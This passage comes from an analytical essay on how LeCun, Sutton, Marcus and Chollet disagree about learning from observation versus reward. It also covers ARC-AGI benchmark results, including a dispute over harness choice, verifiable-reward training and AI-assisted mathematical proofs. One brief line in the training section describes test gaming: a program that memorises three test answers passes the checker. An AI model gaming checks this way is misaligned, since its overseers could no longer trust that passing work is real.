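An untrained model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has p = 0.00001. Seeing the answer gives it 16.6 bits, while a pass or fail gives it about 0.00018 bits on average, some 90,000 times less. At p = 0.5, both give one bit. Above that, the second formula gives the larger number because it averages over results the model hasn't seen yet, while the first measures the surprise after seeing the answer. A reward still doesn't teach more than the answer if there is only one right answer, since anyone who knows it can also tell whether a guess was right.

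This is a good argument for LeCun's order of training, because prediction can raise p enough to make rewards informative, but it is a weaker argument for his proportions. According to the essay, the bits from a reward may be worth more because they directly concern the task. LeCun warns in his slides that the millions of bits are "unreliable". His later design, JEPA, discards most of them as unpredictable detail, and nobody has measured how many useful bits are left.

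Researchers at DeepMind answered LeCun with a picture of a cake covered in cherries. Pieter Abbeel of the University of California, Berkeley, showed it in a 2017 talk, along with a method called hindsight experience replay. Suppose a robot tries to push a puck to point A, but the puck ends up at point B. Ordinary reinforcement learning would treat this as a failure and give no reward. Abbeel's method also stores the attempt as if B had been the goal, so it counts as a success. This gives the robot much more feedback, but the method only suits tasks where an accidental result could have been a goal.

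Sutton told Patel that his agent learns mostly from what it observes, not from reward alone. LeCun's estimate of a few bits therefore applies to what LeCun's slides call "pure" reinforcement learning, not to Sutton's proposal.

### Why watching can mislead

A machine that only watches sees what followed each action, but not what would have followed a different one. Suppose it has 200 morning recordings of a driver approaching the same bend. Half were made when there was black ice, which the camera can't show. The driver usually knows about the ice from feeling the car slide earlier.

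| Road | Driver | Drives | Skids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icy | Slows early | 90 | 18 |
| Icy | Keeps speed | 10 | 5 |
| Dry | Slows early | 10 | 0 |
| Dry | Keeps speed | 90 | 0 |

Slowing down cuts the risk of skidding on ice from 50% to 20%. Across all mornings, a driver who always slowed would skid 10% of the time, and one who never slowed would skid 25% of the time. But the machine can't distinguish icy mornings from dry ones. It finds 18 skids in the 100 drives where the driver slowed and 5 in the 100 where the driver didn't, so slowing down seems to more than triple the risk.

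The ice is a hidden common cause, because it makes the driver slow down and also makes the car skid. In Judea Pearl's notation, P(skid | slow) is 0.18, while P(skid | do(slow)) is 0.10. Someone watching the car needs the first number to predict a skid, while a driver deciding whether to slow down needs the second. More recordings of the same kind would only make the machine's estimate of the first number more precise, and that is the wrong number for the driver's decision. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026) analyses the same gap in language-model agents built from several modules, where a hidden factor can affect both the agent's choice of action and what happens in the modules that depend on it.

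To fix this example, the choice to slow down has to be independent of the ice. Labelling the actions isn't enough, since the machine can already observe whether the car slowed. If a coin toss decided whether to slow down on each of the 200 mornings, there would be, on average, 10 skids in 100 drives with slowing and 25 in 100 without, which would correctly show the effect of slowing. But the expected total would be 35 skids instead of 23. According to Hongzheng Wang's review, LeCun's 2022 position paper gives this sort of harm as a reason to learn largely by observation, since acting in the real world is expensive and dangerous. A simulator avoids real skids, but it only helps if its designers thought to include ice.

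An easier fix is to record the hidden cause, for example with a sensor for road temperature, and compare icy mornings only with other icy mornings. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) sets two general conditions for learning the effects of actions from recordings. Nothing unrecorded may influence both the action and the outcome, and the data must include enough examples of each action.

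Recordings of experts often break the second condition. If the driver slows at every bend, a model can ignore the action it is given and still predict every recording correctly. It may then predict the usual safe result even when asked what would happen at full speed. *AnyGoal* (2026) describes how a model of actions can turn into a model of the expert's habits this way. The model's developers would also need recordings of failed and altered actions, as *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends, and tests that start from the same situation and change one action.

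Most video on the internet has no action labels. A network can be trained to infer the actions from how the picture changes, but pictures also change for other reasons. Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues tested this approach in *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (2025), using four simulated bodies that run, hop or walk, with moving videos behind them and a shaking camera. The network confused this background movement with actions. When the team supplied the true actions for 2.5% of the data during this training, the resulting controllers performed 4.2 times better on average, but still only 44% as well as a controller trained with every action labelled. LeCun's group also combined unlabelled and labelled data, training V-JEPA 2 on a great deal of video and then on a little labelled robot data.

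An agent that learns from its own actions has an advantage here because it knows what it did and can base its choices only on what it has sensed. A robot driver that can't detect ice can't slow down because of it, so ice can't be a hidden common cause of the driver's actions and their results. The agent still has to try each action sometimes and keep track of the information behind its choices. This seems to be the best technical argument for Sutton's approach.

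Acting doesn't teach a machine everything it needs to know. In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun pointed out that people learned to predict the planets without being able to move them. He distinguished models that predict how the world will change from causal models, which take an action as an additional input, and said any intelligent system needs to predict the results of actions. A language model can also read about an experiment that someone else ran. So a machine can learn about causes without acting itself, provided that someone has acted and properly recorded what happened.

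### What babies and animals do

In *Energy-Based Learning*, LeCun (2021) asked how humans and animals learn so quickly and answered, "Not supervised. Not Reinforced." He thinks babies learn how the world works largely by observation, with very little interaction at first. In September 2026 he told a computer vision conference that babies under three months can hardly affect the world, although he acknowledged that some psychologists think babies interact with it constantly (雷峰网). Sutton says infants wave their hands and move their eyes without anyone showing them which movements to make. He told Patel that animals have basic learning processes for prediction and for trial and error, but none for imitation.

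Watching is different from imitating. LeCun describes babies as predicting what they see without necessarily copying it, and Sutton accepts prediction as a basic process. In the same 2026 talk, LeCun said that imitation learning needs huge amounts of data and works only for the task people recorded. Sutton's rejection of imitation is therefore mainly an argument against pretraining on human text, and LeCun partly agrees with him.

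Since the late 1970s, psychologists have reported that very young babies copy adults who stick out their tongues or open their mouths. This would be remarkable, because a baby would have to match the adult's face with movements of its own face, which it can't see. *Faces and Voices Processing in Human and Primate Brains* describes how these studies led to the idea that people are born with a special ability to imitate. For *Positive evidence for neonatal imitation*, Nagy, Pilling and colleagues (2019) filmed 42 babies no more than three days old and found that they copied finger gestures and a head tilt as well as tongue movements.

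The overall evidence is much less clear. *Enactivism and neonatal imitation* summarises Ray and Heyes's review of 37 experiments on 17 gestures, which found reliably positive results only for sticking out the tongue. Babies may do that when anything excites them, so even this result may not be imitation. In *Neonatal Imitation*, Vincini, Jhang and colleagues (2017) concluded that the question was not settled. Sutton can reasonably say that nobody has shown imitation to be present from birth.

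His broader claim about animals is harder to defend. A young zebra finch memorises an adult's song and then practises until its own song resembles it. Even squirrels, Sutton's favourite example, can learn from each other. In 1980, Weigl and Hanson reported that red squirrels got better at opening hickory nuts after watching an experienced squirrel. Sutton accepts that human hunters pass on skills by imitation, but he calls this a small addition to prediction and trial and error.

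LeCun also underestimates what young babies can do. In 1980, DeCasper and Fifer found that newborns changed the rhythm of their sucking when one rhythm let them hear their mother's voice instead of another woman's. Babies of about ten weeks can barely grasp objects, but they already learn from consequences: they kick more when a ribbon connects their leg to a mobile. But Saffran and colleagues found in 1996 that two minutes of listening, with no reward, was enough for eight-month-olds to learn which syllables tend to follow each other.

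In a famous 1963 experiment, Held and Hein compared watching with acting by putting pairs of kittens in a kind of carousel, where one kitten walked and its movement carried the other around in a basket. Both saw much the same things, and they spent the rest of their time in the dark. The walking kittens later stretched out their paws when approaching a surface and avoided an apparent drop, but the carried ones didn't. This suggests that seeing alone isn't enough to learn to guide movement by sight. It is weaker evidence about knowledge in general, and the carried kittens recovered after about two days of moving freely in the light.

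### Cost and reward

The two designs have more in common than the cake suggests. LeCun's 2017 slides even cite Dyna, a program Sutton published in 1991 that learns a model and tries out actions in it "in your head". The main parts correspond like this:

| Job | LeCun's machine | Sutton's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Says how good or bad a state is | Built-in cost | Reward |
| Estimates what will come later | Critic | Value function |
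| Predicts what an action will do | World model | Transition model |
| Chooses actions | Actor that searches for a low-cost plan | Learned policy, helped by planning |

One difference is that LeCun's planner can calculate how its cost changes with its actions. Suppose the cost of moving an arm to position x is (x − 3)². At x = 1 the cost is 4 and its slope is −4, so the planner can work out that increasing x slightly would lower the cost. An agent that only receives a reward of −4 at x = 1 has to try another position to find out which direction is better. If it learns a model that predicts reward, it can do much the same as LeCun's planner.

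LeCun calls this method model-predictive control. In a post reproduced in Gold's *MPC Outshines RL in Trials*, he says he has preferred it to reinforcement learning since at least 2016. He argues that a machine with a good world model and a good objective can do a new task without practice. In talks, he has recommended using reinforcement learning only to correct the world model or the critic when a plan doesn't produce the predicted result.

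In *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (2025), Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, including LeCun, compared the approaches on simulated navigation tasks. Planning with a JEPA world model needed less data and worked better in unfamiliar layouts, while reinforcement learning without a world model gained most from large amounts of good data. This supports planning with a model, but Sutton also wants machines to do that. The training data included the agent's actions, so the result doesn't show that passive video would be enough.

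LeCun's two conditions also take more work than they appear to. Measuring the distance to a goal picture is easy, but somebody has to turn "make the patient comfortable" into a cost function. In his 2017 slides, LeCun proposes training part of the objective by working out what human trainers want from what they do. This is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers the reward behind someone's actions.

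### What still divides them

Marcus would worry about either machine if it had no explicit structure. In 2018 he pointed to a reward-trained program for the Atari game Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. The program seemed to have mastered the game, but its performance collapsed when researchers moved the paddle up slightly. He took this as a sign that it had learned what to do on particular screens without learning about paddles and walls. Sutton could reply that the program should have been allowed to keep learning after the change, though a person would hardly need to.

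Chollet cares more about how much experience a machine needs than where it comes from, so he counts both hours of video and hours of trial and error against its efficiency. Choosing good experiments should make a machine much more efficient. In the driving example, it could learn from 200 coin tosses something it would get wrong from a million ordinary recordings.

LeCun and Sutton still disagree about when to introduce reward. LeCun would first train a world model without reward, mostly on recordings of things the machine didn't do, and then use a cost function to plan. Sutton would have the agent act from the start and keep building features that help it solve its subtasks and gain reward.

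A network trained only to predict video might predict almost as well if it ignored a dashboard warning light, because the light is tiny and rarely comes on. An agent that had once ruined an engine would have a good reason to watch for it. But an agent that learned only what served its present reward could have trouble when its goal changed, because the new goal might depend on things it had no reason to notice before.

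## What did the ARC tests show when language-model systems passed them?

The ARC tests, released in three versions since 2019, are the longest-running record of how AI systems handle unfamiliar tasks. Language models scored close to zero on each version at first and very well later. The time between the low and high scores has shrunk from about five years to less than six months.

### Puzzles and games

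ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) consist of grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Here is a simple made-up example, in which R, B and G are red, blue and green squares and the dots are empty ones:

```
Example 1              Example 2              New grid
before     after       before     after       before     after
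R R . B    R R . .     B B . G    . . . G     . G . .    ?
R . . .    R . . .     . . . G    . . . G     R . . B
. . . G    . . . .     B B . G    . . . G     R . B B
```

After the first example, a solver might think the rule is to keep the red squares, the shape in the top left corner or the most common colour. The second example rules out all three, because it has no red, and blue is both in the top left corner and the most common colour. Keeping the largest connected shape fits both examples, so the answer is only the three blue squares. The solver gets two attempts and must get every square right.

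Case and Danger point out that no two ARC puzzles have the same rule. A programmer therefore can't write the rules in advance, and a puzzle's two to six examples are far too few to train an ordinary neural network. For ARC-AGI-2, the designers removed the puzzles that a blind search could solve and usually combined two or more rules. In the example above, the solver might also have to recolour the surviving shape to match the smallest one, turning it green. A typical attempt takes a person 2.3 minutes. In *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), its technical report on that year's contest, the foundation says its human study established that people with no training can solve every puzzle in ARC-AGI-2, though one person may not be able to solve them all.

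ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched on 25 March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games. The player sees a grid and has a few possible actions, but gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. To win, it has to explore, figure out how the game works and what the goal is, and plan how to reach it.

The score depends on how few actions the player needs. When the foundation launched the test, it scored each completed level by comparing the player with a strong human who was also new to the game:

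level score = (human's actions / player's actions)²

If the human needed 20 actions, a player that needs 40 scores 25%, and one that needs 200 scores 1%. A low score can therefore mean that a player finished the levels inefficiently or that it never finished them. ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, while OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. Both can be true because ordinary players lose marks for unnecessary actions even when they win.

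### From GPT-3 to GPT-5.6 Sol

GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020, and GPT-4o reached only 5% in 2024. That December, o3 scored 75.7% within the foundation's $10,000 spending limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. Chollet gave these figures in a statement that Willison (2024) reproduced.

OpenAI had trained o3 on some of the public ARC puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes a test on 100 puzzles that weren't public, so that training couldn't have given o3 the answers. But it would have taught o3 the format and recurring ideas, so the jump from 5% probably overstates how much better o3 was at learning something new.

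Scores were low again at first on ARC-AGI-2, but they soon rose. By November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 45% at $77.16 per puzzle. According to TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025), a small company called Poetiq then reached 54% at $30.57 per puzzle. Poetiq did this without a new model of its own. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* explains that Poetiq's software directs an existing language model to write a program for each puzzle, runs the program, has the model fix any errors, and combines several independent runs. ARC Prize called 2025 the "Year of the Refinement Loop" because so many of the best systems worked by repeated correction. This approach is close to the guided program search that Chollet recommends, with a language model guiding the search.

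The foundation also found a sign that models had learned about ARC itself. ARC files represent colours as numbers, and Gemini's written reasoning named the right colour for each number, although nobody had told it which was which. Gemini had evidently seen a good deal of ARC material in training, so it already knew the format, though it still had to solve puzzles with new rules.

Scores fell back to almost zero on ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that in the spring of 2026 the foundation studied 160 games played by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7, and that both models scored below 1%. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's best model in July, scored 7.8%. Claude Opus 5 was at 30.2% by early September, according to Pixel Magazine.

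### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and ARC Prize published its results. The foundation had tested the model with its standard harness, which carries forward only the model's own notes, and with the Provider Adapter, which also preserves its private reasoning and condenses the conversation when it gets too long. The foundation repeated both tests with different amounts of reasoning (costs are to the nearest $100):

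| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,100 | 98.6% for $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% for $37,300 | 98.4% for $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,700 | 99.9% for $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% for $48,100 | 98.4% for $19,300 |

Unusually, the tests cost less to run when Astra reasoned more. Every action needs another call to the model, and Astra took fewer actions when it reasoned for longer about each one. In the Provider Adapter run at maximum effort, it beat the median human tester on 96% of the levels.

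OpenAI announced only the 99.9%. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that many people, including reporters at her own publication, compared this figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The fair comparison is between Sol's score and the 62.7% Astra scored on the standard harness. That is still an eightfold improvement in less than two months, so the choice of harness can't explain most of the progress between the two models.

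### Does memory belong to the model or the harness?

The argument about harnesses had started in July, when OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol was so bad at simple games and found two causes, both in the standard harness of the time.

The harness deleted Sol's private reasoning after every action. Sol still had a list of its earlier moves, with brief notes, but not the plans or discoveries behind them, so it had to work the game out again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once it exceeded 175,000 characters in total. A full screen in these games has 64 rows of 64 squares, or 4,096 characters, so the record could hold only about 40 screens.

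OpenAI then turned on two settings that it already used in its own products. One kept the model's reasoning, and the other summarised the older parts of a long conversation instead of deleting them. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, fairly close to the average human tester's 48%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

The foundation had chosen a plain harness so that models would compete on equal terms and their weaknesses would be easy to see. On this view, a good player should be able to write down whatever it will need later. OpenAI replied that its models learn to reason with access to their earlier thoughts, so a test that discards those thoughts after every move measures a setup that no customer uses. The conditions for human testers also support OpenAI's argument, since the testers could remember their thoughts between moves.

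Whatever a language model learns while playing has to stay in its context, which the harness controls, so it is hard to say whether memory belongs to the model. It is more useful to ask what people put into the memory software. If the software only stores what happened, the model has to do the rest, and the score fairly measures how well the whole system copes with something new. Some of the credit should go to the engineers if the software contains hints about the games.

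The evidence suggests that simple storage is enough. Constantin notes that Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even when the foundation set its reasoning effort to none. That setting should have left very little private reasoning to preserve, so most of the benefit probably came from a better record of the game. Later results fit this explanation. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors won first prize for a paper on letting a model use code to search a complete history of what it saw and did. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a similar design, in which the agent looks up old moves in a log outside its context. Neither method depends on hidden reasoning that only the model's developer can store.

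The foundation now publishes both kinds of score. On 4 December 2026 it released its results for the year, and the two kinds were still far apart:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The harness can also change which model looks better. GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% and Gemini 4 Argon 49.8%, but with the adapter they are only about two points apart. Which model is best at unfamiliar games depends on whether keeping good notes counts as part of the skill.

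### The offline contest

The foundation also runs a contest for teams outside the large companies. Their programs have to work offline, so they can't send puzzles to a commercial model. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* gives the budget as $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each. The target on ARC-AGI-2 was 85%, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*.

The 2025 winner, a team from NVIDIA called NVARC, scored 24%. NVIDIA says the team fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights, which is tiny compared with the leading commercial models. In 2026, Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, and three other teams also passed 85%. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) calls Chen's prize the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. Within about a year, the best score for a few cents' worth of computing had passed the score Poetiq got for $30 a puzzle.

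Progress on the games was slower. Tufa Labs won the games contest with 72.56%, and nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize. The company had already won a mid-year award for a small language model that plays by writing Python programs. ARC Prize reported that hand-made tools made this system worse, as one would expect from Sutton's "Bitter Lesson".

Two smaller projects matter more for Chollet's argument because they used no pretrained language model. Faisal mentions a network with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. It beat the score NVARC had achieved a year earlier with a model about 50 times larger. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer on about a thousand puzzles, using a single graphics card for an hour and a half. It scored 44% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. He considers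 the test unsolved as a measure of learning from little data, not counting language models and systems trained on large amounts of artificial data.

The highest scores don't show whether machines can learn from as few examples as people do, because the winning systems may have practised on huge numbers of similar puzzles. It is still hard to compare Vakde's network with people, because it had seen only coloured grids, while an adult who sees an ARC puzzle for the first time has spent decades looking at objects and moving them around.

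### A solver with no neural network

Case and Danger built AlexNot to find out how far a system could get without a neural network. It starts with a population of small programs, changes them repeatedly, and keeps the ones that give the shortest description of the examples. A description includes the program and the corrections for any mistakes it makes, so a short program that gets one square wrong can beat a long one that gets everything right. Hand-written detectors, based on core knowledge such as counting and movement, guide which changes the system tries.

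AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 set, equivalent to 16 of its 120 puzzles. ARC Prize lists the third-placed team of 2025 at 12.6%, so AlexNot would have been competitive a year earlier, at less than a five-thousandth of the cost. The comparison slightly favors AlexNot because the contest used hidden puzzles, while anyone can study the public ones.

The combined entry is better evidence for hybrids. NVARC scored 24% alone and 31.53% on the contest leaderboard when combined with AlexNot. If AlexNot also solves about 13% of the hidden puzzles, NVARC must have missed more than half of those. This is only a rough estimate, because the two scores may come from different sets of hidden puzzles. Still, it suggests that searching for explicit programs and training a network fail on partly different puzzles, as Marcus and Chollet would expect.

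AlexNot doesn't show that symbols are necessary. By December the best entries scored nearly three times as much as the combination, and the 76-million-weight network beat it without AlexNot. Case and Danger themselves don't want researchers to go back to purely symbolic AI. The strongest argument for their approach is that it is cheap and people can read every step. AlexNot also depends on detectors its designers wrote, which Chollet would count as built-in knowledge.

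### Are Astra's symbols a victory for Marcus?

ARC Prize found that Astra wrote down the mechanics of each unfamiliar game as logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of details. Earlier models had done this much less well. In one game, Astra wrote a note that included "L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1" to record the level, the direction of a hub and the lengths of some mechanisms.

Marcus responded the same day. He had campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, often against great hostility, and he called it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that an OpenAI product now built them. But he said his reaction was very tentative. He thought the key question was how robust the ability is, and he was disappointed that outsiders knew so little about how the system worked. As far as he knew, no AI had yet managed any of the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage.

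Marcus is right about what the notes are. They list particular things and their current properties, and Astra updates them as the game goes on, much like the cognitive model in his 2020 programme. Astra also seems to rely on them, since it scored 62.7% in the standard harness, where the notes are its main way to carry conclusions forward. Researchers could easily test this by changing a single entry in the notes, such as a length, and checking whether Astra's next moves change to match. If Astra played on as before, it must be keeping its real record of the game somewhere else.

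But a supporter of deep learning can cite the same notes as evidence for that approach. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, no engineer gave Astra this shorthand or a symbolic module for using it. A neural network trained on text, and then by reinforcement learning, produced symbols when they were useful. Browning and LeCun argued in 2022 that a machine could acquire symbols this way, although they expected it to learn about the physical world first. A more mundane possibility is that OpenAI trained Astra on examples of good notes.

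The result supports Marcus's view that a good reasoner needs explicit records, but it counts against the idea that engineers have to build in the record-keeping. Testing robustness, which Marcus asks about, would help to separate these two claims. If a learned notation breaks down in longer or messier games and a built-in database doesn't, there is still a case for building in a database.

### World models, efficiency and continual learning

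These results are harder to reconcile with LeCun's diagnosis than with Marcus's. The foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 to test whether a system can build a causal model of an unfamiliar environment and use it to reach a goal, and says Astra "clears this bar". A language-model system can therefore learn what its actions do and use that knowledge to plan, at least in a small world.

The games suit language models very well, though. The harness gives the model each screen as text, and every square is one of 16 colours, so the possible values form a finite list. LeCun thinks this condition made next-token prediction work for language. The same action in the same situation also always gives the same result. A camera image of a kitchen has none of these advantages. LeCun can still make the narrower claim that language models can't build such a model from raw sensory data, but he can no longer say that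 they can't predict or plan at all.

Chollet considers efficiency the important change, because a system can't get a high score on ARC-AGI-3 by trying everything. Practice on similar games could still help explain a high score, a concern that readers of The Algorithmic Bridge raised before Astra's release. ARC Prize keeps some games hidden so that nobody can memorise them, but a player who has seen thousands of other grid games will still guess faster what a locked door looks like.

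The harness dispute is probably the part of the ARC results most relevant to Sutton's view. Sol played badly when the harness kept deleting what it had worked out, and scored about three times as high when the harness preserved it. This supports Sutton's general point that learning during use matters a great deal, but the improvement came from stored text, with no change to the weights.

ARC-AGI-3 can't show whether stored text is enough, because its games are so short that notes can hold everything a player needs. Several hundred games in a row would be a better way to compare agents that keep notes with agents that update their weights.

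According to Faisal, the foundation plans to launch its next test, ARC-AGI-4, in early 2027, with tasks that require coming up with new ideas rather than applying known ones.

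## What do results in mathematics, programming and robotics show?

Language-model systems have made their most striking progress in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check much of the work. LeCun, Marcus and Sutton all regard mathematics as a special case, for different reasons. Robotics and driving have no such automatic check, and LeCun thinks they show what language models can't do.

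### Training on answers a computer can check

With a verifiable reward, developers can train a model on a problem without having anyone's solution to it. One round of training might go like this:

1. The model writes eight attempts at the same problem. They differ because the software picks each token partly at random.
2. A checker gives each attempt 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. Suppose two are correct, so the average is 0.25.
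3. The software subtracts the average from each score. The correct attempts now have 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25.
4. It adjusts the weights in proportion to these numbers, so the tokens in the correct attempts become more likely and those in the wrong attempts slightly less likely.
5. The model moves on to another problem.

This is a simplified form of group relative policy optimisation, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in 2024. It assigns credit crudely, because a pointless detour in a correct attempt gets the same boost as the key idea. This tends to even out over many problems, since such detours also appear in wrong attempts.

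If all eight attempts fail, every adjusted score is zero and the model learns nothing. For a model that succeeds with probability p, the chance of getting a useful mixture of right and wrong attempts is:

P(mixture) = 1 − p^8 − (1 − p)^8

If a model has a 25% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, the chance that at least one of eight independent attempts succeeds is about 90%. If it has a 1% chance on each attempt, that falls to about 8%. The best training problems are therefore ones the model can sometimes solve. As it improves, it can solve harder problems, and it can eventually find solutions that no person has written down.

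The method is only as good as the checker. Programmers usually check a program by running it on a few test cases, but a "sorting program" that only stores the answers to three test lists would pass all three tests. Mathematical proofs allow a much stricter check.

### What Lean and mathlib contribute

Lean is a programming language in which people and models can write mathematical statements and proofs. Here is a small example:

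```
theorem even_sum (a b : ℕ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) :
    Even (a + b) := ha.add hb
```

Everything before ":=" is the statement that the sum of two even whole numbers is even. The rest is the proof, which applies a theorem from mathlib, Lean's main library, to the two assumptions. If someone changed the second assumption to "Odd b", Lean would reject the proof.

In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof against the rules of logic. Programs called tactics fill in routine steps, and the Mathlib library supplies definitions and known theorems that new proofs can use. A model can submit an unfinished proof, use Lean's error message to revise it and try again. Developers can use the result of the final check as a reward in training.

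Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. The mathematician Idrissi (2026) stresses in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* that somebody still has to do this.

### Two proofs

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all the "non-trivial" zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. It matters because it limits how irregular the prime numbers can be. There are 455,052,511 primes below ten billion, and the standard estimate is too high by only about 3,100. The hypothesis implies that the estimate's error for primes up to x never grows much faster than √x.

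On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he found with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people have ever written, according to Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026). Nobody could check that much by reading it. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it within a day, as they describe in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and two tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Several independent checkers then accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved unable to accept a false one.

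Alpöge had been preparing for the problem since he was a student. He steered the work towards combining two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting. Claude carried them over to the full problem, using areas of number theory that Alpöge knew less well. For example, Claude worked out how many times to repeat the central construction.

The invariant subspace problem is about operators, which are rules that turn each vector in a space into another vector. When a globe spins, nearly every point on it moves but the axis stays where it is, so the axis is an invariant subspace of the rotation. Mathematicians wanted to know whether something similar always happens in a Hilbert space with infinitely many dimensions. Such a space has lengths and angles, as ordinary space does. Must every operator that stretches vectors by no more than a fixed factor leave some smaller subspace in place? (The subspace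 has to be closed, which means that it contains its own limits, and it has to be more than the single point zero.)

The answer to the invariant subspace problem is no. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) recounts how two specialists, Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen, announced in 2013 that the answer was yes, then withdrew their proof after someone found a gap. On 14 November 2026, an internal research version of Claude found a counterexample. Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument and helped improve the wording, and the company released a five-page paper on 2 December.

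Nine days before Claude found the proof, it had read a construction from an October result by OpenAI on an easier version of the problem. OpenAI's operator is made of blocks separated by projections that commute with the operator. Each projection gives an invariant subspace, so that operator couldn't settle the harder question. Claude instead linked copies of the same block with small perturbations, which left no invariant subspace.

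This proof also has a Lean version. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) counted 3,753 lines, about 1/4,500 the length of the Riemann proof, and three separate checkers accepted the proof. The mathematician Cătălin Badea has already published a walkthrough for human readers. A similar explanation of the Riemann proof will take longer. Rubinstein's working guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), is 265 pages long and still takes thirteen of the ingredients as given.

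### Did people, symbols or checkable answers do the work?

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but gave most of the credit to Alpöge's months of guidance, to Lean and mathlib, and to the fact that computers can check proofs, rather than to the language model. He thought current AI couldn't have done it alone.

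An earlier attempt supports his point about human guidance. In August, Anthropic reported that a Claude model had tried the Riemann hypothesis at its request and failed. But the model improved a known lower bound on a related question from 41.6% to 67.2%, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. Anthropic called this an unintended by-product and didn't expect the techniques to lead to a proof. The full proof came three months later, with Alpöge's help. Claude may also have improved in the meantime, so the comparison doesn't show how much his help contributed.

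The invariant subspace proof considerably weakens Marcus's point. It came out ten days after his post, and the paper credits the argument itself to the model. People presumably chose the problem, and earlier work supplied an important starting point, but that is true of most human mathematics too. Marcus may still be right that the Riemann proof needed Alpöge, but he can no longer treat a guiding mathematician as a general requirement for solving famous problems.

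He also compared the Riemann proof to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, which he described as an amazing use of "brute force" that didn't generalise to much else. The comparison is somewhat apt for a proof that would fill 250,000 pages, but it fits a five-page proof badly, because the important step there was a change of construction that a specialist can follow. Deep Blue also could only play chess, whereas language models that do mathematics can write programs and work out unfamiliar games.

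Marcus has a stronger case about symbolic tools, at least for the Riemann proof, because without Lean nobody could know whether it was right. But checking a proof is different from finding one, and language models can do hard mathematics without a symbolic checker at hand. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, writing in ordinary language without Lean, though their developers may have used a symbolic checker in training. People were also able to confirm the argument for the invariant subspace problem by reading it.

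In October, OpenAI released 372 papers of AI-generated mathematics. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) thinks they could lead to many further results once people understand the ideas. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, complained that the company had given no failure rate. That rate matters because 372 successes in 500 attempts would suggest a very different kind of system from 372 in 50,000.

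Marcus's remaining explanation, that mathematics has answers a computer can check, is the best of the three. He says he predicted in 2024 that methods that rely on verification would help more with mathematics than with other subjects, and so far they have.

### Are proofs predictable sequences?

According to 凤凰网, LeCun says language models succeed at programming and mathematics because such work consists of predictable sequences, unlike most information in the real world. If "predictable" means that a model can guess the next step from texts it has seen, this explanation doesn't fit original proofs. Most of the words in a proof are easy to predict once the author has chosen a method, but choosing the method is the hard part. Claude linked copies of a block instead of keeping them apart, though no text described doing so. The existing literature was, if anything, misleading, since Per Enflo,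 one of the best-known specialists in the field, had argued in 2023 that every such operator has an invariant subspace.

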